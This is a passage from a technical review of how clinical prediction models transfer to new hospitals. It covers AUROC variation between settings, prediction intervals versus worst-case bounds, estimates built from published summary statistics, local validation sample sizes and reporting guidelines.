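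Jin and colleagues limit their claim to settings like these projects, where the laboratories tried to do the same thing and differed by accident. As a counterexample, they give two studies, one that recruits students and another that recruits middle-aged people. Many differences between hospitals are also deliberate, such as a stroke centre receiving the most serious cases from its region. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tries to handle both accidental and deliberate differences by modelling a systematic shift that the covariates can explain, followed by a random shift that also affects outcomes.

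Some clinical evidence also links measurable differences between populations to lost performance. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients at six hospitals who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Models were worse calibrated at hospitals whose patients had a larger KL divergence from the development data, with rank correlations of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy. But this divergence included the outcome, so an evaluator could not calculate it before the target's outcomes were available. The difference in average outcomes alone predicted calibration about as well or better, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.74. A hospital can often supply that average without sharing patient records.

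### How much AUROC varies between settings

Past validations give a more direct measure of how much performance changes. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, used 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiovascular models to estimate how much a model's true AUROC varies between settings, apart from sampling error. Half the models had two validations or fewer, too few to estimate this variation for each model separately, so they estimated its distribution across all 469. The standard deviation between settings, written τ, averaged 0.055.

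A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that each setting has its own true AUROC, drawn from a common distribution. Its approximate 95% prediction interval for a new setting is

pooled AUROC ± 1.96 × √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the pooled AUROC. More validations reduce SE but not τ. If τ is 0.05, the interval is therefore at least 0.1 in each direction however many validations there are. A model with an average AUROC of 0.7 could have 0.6 at one hospital and 0.8 at another.

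van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the usual methods grossly underestimate this uncertainty when a model has fewer than five validations. They propose using the distribution of τ from all the models as a starting point for each one. Suppose a model's only validation gives an AUROC of 0.78 with a standard error of 0.01. The confidence interval is 0.76 to 0.80, but with τ = 0.055 the prediction interval for the next hospital is about 0.67 to 0.89.

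The variation can be smaller among similar hospitals. *COMBIO* (2026) tested a formula based on routine blood tests at 112 eICU hospitals. The formula's median AUROC for predicting death was 0.703, and half the hospitals were between 0.674 and 0.725. A little under half of the variance in AUROC was due to chance, which implies a τ of roughly 0.03.

Published meta-analyses often give much wider intervals. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* pools 34 reports and gives an average AUROC of 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* gives an average of 0.794 and a prediction interval of 0.512 to 0.934. These analyses combine different models, so their prediction intervals cover the AUROC expected in a new study of some model of that type. They are not a suitable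 range for a hospital considering one particular model.

A prediction interval and a worst-case bound can differ greatly for the same model. The two-group model has an AUROC of 0.775. If its AUROC varied as much as a typical cardiovascular model's, its prediction interval would be about 0.67 to 0.88, whereas its worst case at α = 50% is 0.5. The interval assumes that the new hospital is another draw from the same pool, and about one hospital in 20 should fall outside it, possibly far outside. The worst-case bound holds for every population in its shift set, but it doesn't give the probability that a hospital will come near the limit or fall outside the set.

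The interval reflects every difference that affected past validations, such as new equipment or a different definition of the outcome, without anyone having to list them. It is therefore better suited to a vendor or regulator considering many similar hospitals. If a hospital knows how it differs from those in the pool, a bound on that difference is more relevant.

### What a few figures from the target can do

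Two percentages from the target can narrow the range of possible error rates considerably. If nothing is known about a hospital's patient mix, the four-group model's error rate could be from 4% to 30%. Suppose the older target publishes that 60% of its patients are 65 or over and that clinicians tested 30%, but not how many patients are both older and tested. The share who are both could be from 0% to 30%. The error rate would be 12.4% with a share of 0% and 13.6% with a share of 30%, so the two published figures reduce the width of the range from 26 percentage points to 1.2. This reduction is valid only if the error rate within each group is the same at the target as at the source.

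El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, use such figures to produce a single estimate. They weight the source patients so that their averages match the published ones. Many sets of weights can do this, so they choose the set closest to equal weights, which is an exponential tilt in the published variables. For the older target, this weighting puts 20.5% of patients in the older tested group, close to the true 20%, and gives an error rate of 13.2%.

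The method assumes positivity and *proximity*. Proximity means that, among the distributions that match the published averages, the one nearest to the source is close to the target. If the averages are published separately for patients with and without the outcome, as in the first table of many medical papers, the weights can also capture some of the change in the outcome probability given the covariates.

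In simulations, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 at the source to 0.73 at the target. The estimates were off by 0.011 on average when the correlations between variables changed little, and by 0.043 when they changed a lot. The error grew because published averages contain no information about correlations.

El-Hay and Yanover also used British primary care records to estimate how well three stroke scores would perform in other databases. For ATRIA, one of the three, the estimate's 95% confidence interval overlapped the reported AUROC in three of six databases. In two of the other three, the estimate was still closer to the reported AUROC than the British AUROC was. Some of the misses may be due to how the outcome was defined, since the researchers had to count deaths as strokes in the British data.

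*Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) reports better results from a larger test, which used five large American databases, each in turn as the source and the rest as targets. The error in the estimated AUROC was at most 0.03 in 95% of cases. That is much less than the uncertainty of ±0.1 that van Leeuwen and colleagues found, although their validations covered a wider variety of settings. This suggests that published averages can account for much of the variation between similar databases.

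### When to collect outcomes instead

A small labelled sample from the target can be more useful than a better bound, because it reflects every shift. Suppose the older target has shared its covariates, and the odds of an error in each group could be half to twice those at the source. The error rate is then between 7.4% and 22.1%. A random sample of 100 target patients with known outcomes would give a 95% confidence interval about as wide, without any assumption about the shift. A sample of 400 would halve the width.

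Estimating AUROC locally also takes a manageable number of patients. *powerROC* (2025), a tool for planning validation studies, estimates that 450 intensive care patients, including 90 who died, would give a confidence interval of width 0.1 for one mortality model. Van Leeuwen and colleagues' prediction interval is at least twice as wide when τ is 0.05. Since the width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, about 110 local patients would be as informative as any number of validations elsewhere.

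Small samples work less well for some tasks. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (2026) tested a system that outlines organs on CT scans at a new site. Certifying any setting that kept the average share of missed tissue below 10% took about 22 to 25 local cases. For six of the 12 organs, including the pancreas and gallbladder, 25 cases were not enough to certify a usable setting.

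How many outcomes to collect depends on the decision. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, calculate

value of a study = decisions affected × expected gain per decision − patients recruited × cost per patient.

The gain from a study is the expected improvement in net benefit from choosing with its results instead of without them. The gain is zero if no plausible result would change the choice. So if a credible bound already puts the model's error rate below the hospital's limit, the hospital has little reason to delay adoption to measure the error rate more precisely.

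Outcome data are most valuable when the range of possible error rates includes the limit, as it does here for a limit of 15%. If the true error rate is 17.2%, a typical 95% interval would need more than 1,100 patients to exclude 15%, but an estimate from 400 patients would fall on the correct side of the limit about 88% of the time. In a case study of a COVID-19 model, Sadatsafavi and colleagues likewise found that choosing the best strategy required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely.

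Refining the bound makes more sense when outcomes take years to appear, require an invasive test, or are too rare to collect in useful numbers. The sample also has to be representative. If the hospital knows outcomes only for patients whom clinicians chose to test, the selective labels problem returns.

More local data may not remove all uncertainty about a model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate uncertainty caused by a small validation sample from uncertainty caused by the limited data used to develop the model. In their example, the development data accounted for 12% of the variance in the Brier score but 78% of the variance in the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme. This distinction matters to developers who might rebuild the model, but a hospital that will use it as supplied only needs to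 know how that version performs.

### How often stated ranges have held

Few studies state a range for a clinical model's performance and then check it at a new hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues directly tested a worst-case bound by comparing two hospitals in one network, and the bound held. Such tests are probably rare partly because hardly any public datasets other than eICU cover many hospitals, as *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* notes.

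Many recent multi-hospital studies report how performance varied without stating a range beforehand. For example, *ARMD-Predict* (2026) covers models that predict antibiotic resistance. The largest fall in AUROC it shows was from 0.838 to 0.738, for vancomycin at one outside hospital. That fall is about the largest difference from the average that van Leeuwen and colleagues' interval would allow.

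Most of the evidence on coverage comes from other kinds of prediction or from simulations. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) simulated trials whose results had to apply to a different population, and compared several kinds of interval over 50 repetitions. The table shows its results alongside the others.

| Range | Tested on | How often it held | Width |
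|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction interval for AUROC (van Leeuwen and colleagues) | Cardiovascular models | Close to the stated level | At least 0.2 if τ is 0.05 |
| Hidden shift up to the size of the visible one (Jin and colleagues) | Social science experiments | About 95% for most hypotheses | Much narrower than the worst case |
| Sampling error only, after matching averages (El-Hay and Yanover) | ATRIA stroke score | 3 of 6 databases | Not comparable |
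| No allowance for hidden shift (*Sharp Bounds*) | Simulated trials | 70% | 0.8 |
| Limited hidden shift (*Sharp Bounds*) | Simulated trials | 98% | 1.6 |
| Very conservative worst case (*Sharp Bounds*) | Simulated trials | 100% | 14.6 |

Ranges that allow only for sampling error have clearly failed too often. Ranges with a moderate allowance for hidden shift have done well, and those with an extreme allowance have held but are almost useless. However, the favourable results for moderate allowances come from simulated data and from experiments that laboratories tried to keep identical. The best clinical evidence, from Van Leeuwen and colleagues, concerns a prediction interval rather than a worst-case bound.

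Future tests should measure coverage separately for each hospital. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows why, with data on 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals. The study examined sets of possible outcomes for individual patients, designed to include the true outcome 90% of the time. Calibrating these sets separately for patients with and without a certain measurement brought coverage closer to 90% when the test hospitals were pooled. When each hospital was evaluated separately, the improvement shrank for all three models, and one did slightly worse than without the separate calibration. Part of the reason is that 85% coverage at one hospital and 95% at another can average out to 90%. Pooling could hide failures of bounds on a model's performance in the same way, although the study did not test such bounds.

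### Objections to worst-case bounds

Excessive caution can keep a useful model out of hospitals where it would have worked well. This is a strong objection to very conservative bounds, since an interval 14.6 wide would rule out almost nothing. The objection is weaker when the size of the shift is based on real differences between hospitals. A hospital that rejects the model still has to make decisions, so the evaluator should also calculate the worst case for current practice over the same shift set. If current practice has an even worse worst case, the model's poor worst case is no reason to reject it.

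A model can be evaluated cautiously without being trained for the worst case. In *ARMD-Predict*, a method that trains for the worst-performing group had a median AUROC of 0.711, compared with 0.720 for ordinary training on pooled data.

A bound can also give false comfort if it leaves out a shift that then happens. A single estimate leaves out the same shift and usually others too, but people are more likely to rely on a number described as a worst case. It would help to state the condition along with the number, for example "at most 12.4% if the odds of testing double and nothing else changes", so that the hospital knows which changes to watch for.

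The most serious objection is that a vendor can choose a shift set that makes its model look good, and the source data would not reveal this. In Thams and colleagues' simple hospital example, successive limits on the shift set raised the worst-case accuracy from 16% to 69%. Evaluators can reduce this freedom by publishing the shift set before they calculate the result, basing its size on known hospitals, and reporting the whole curve. A hospital can also ask someone other than the vendor to choose the set.

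### What reporting guidelines ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction models, calls for performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. It also calls for researchers to report differences between hospitals or other clusters if they examined them. It does not call for a worst-case estimate over a shift set. It is unclear whether, by late 2026, any regulator had begun to ask for worst-case bounds as well as results for listed groups.

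Many studies do not specify the population to which their results should apply. *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) examined 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to include an external validation. Only 55.6% specified the kind of transfer they were testing, such as to new sites or later years. Another 25.6% described it vaguely, and the rest only discussed external validation as future work.

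Alpers and Westphal propose that researchers state in advance which patients, clinical settings and technical conditions a performance estimate is meant for, and how these may differ from the development data. An evaluator could define the shift set in the same statement.
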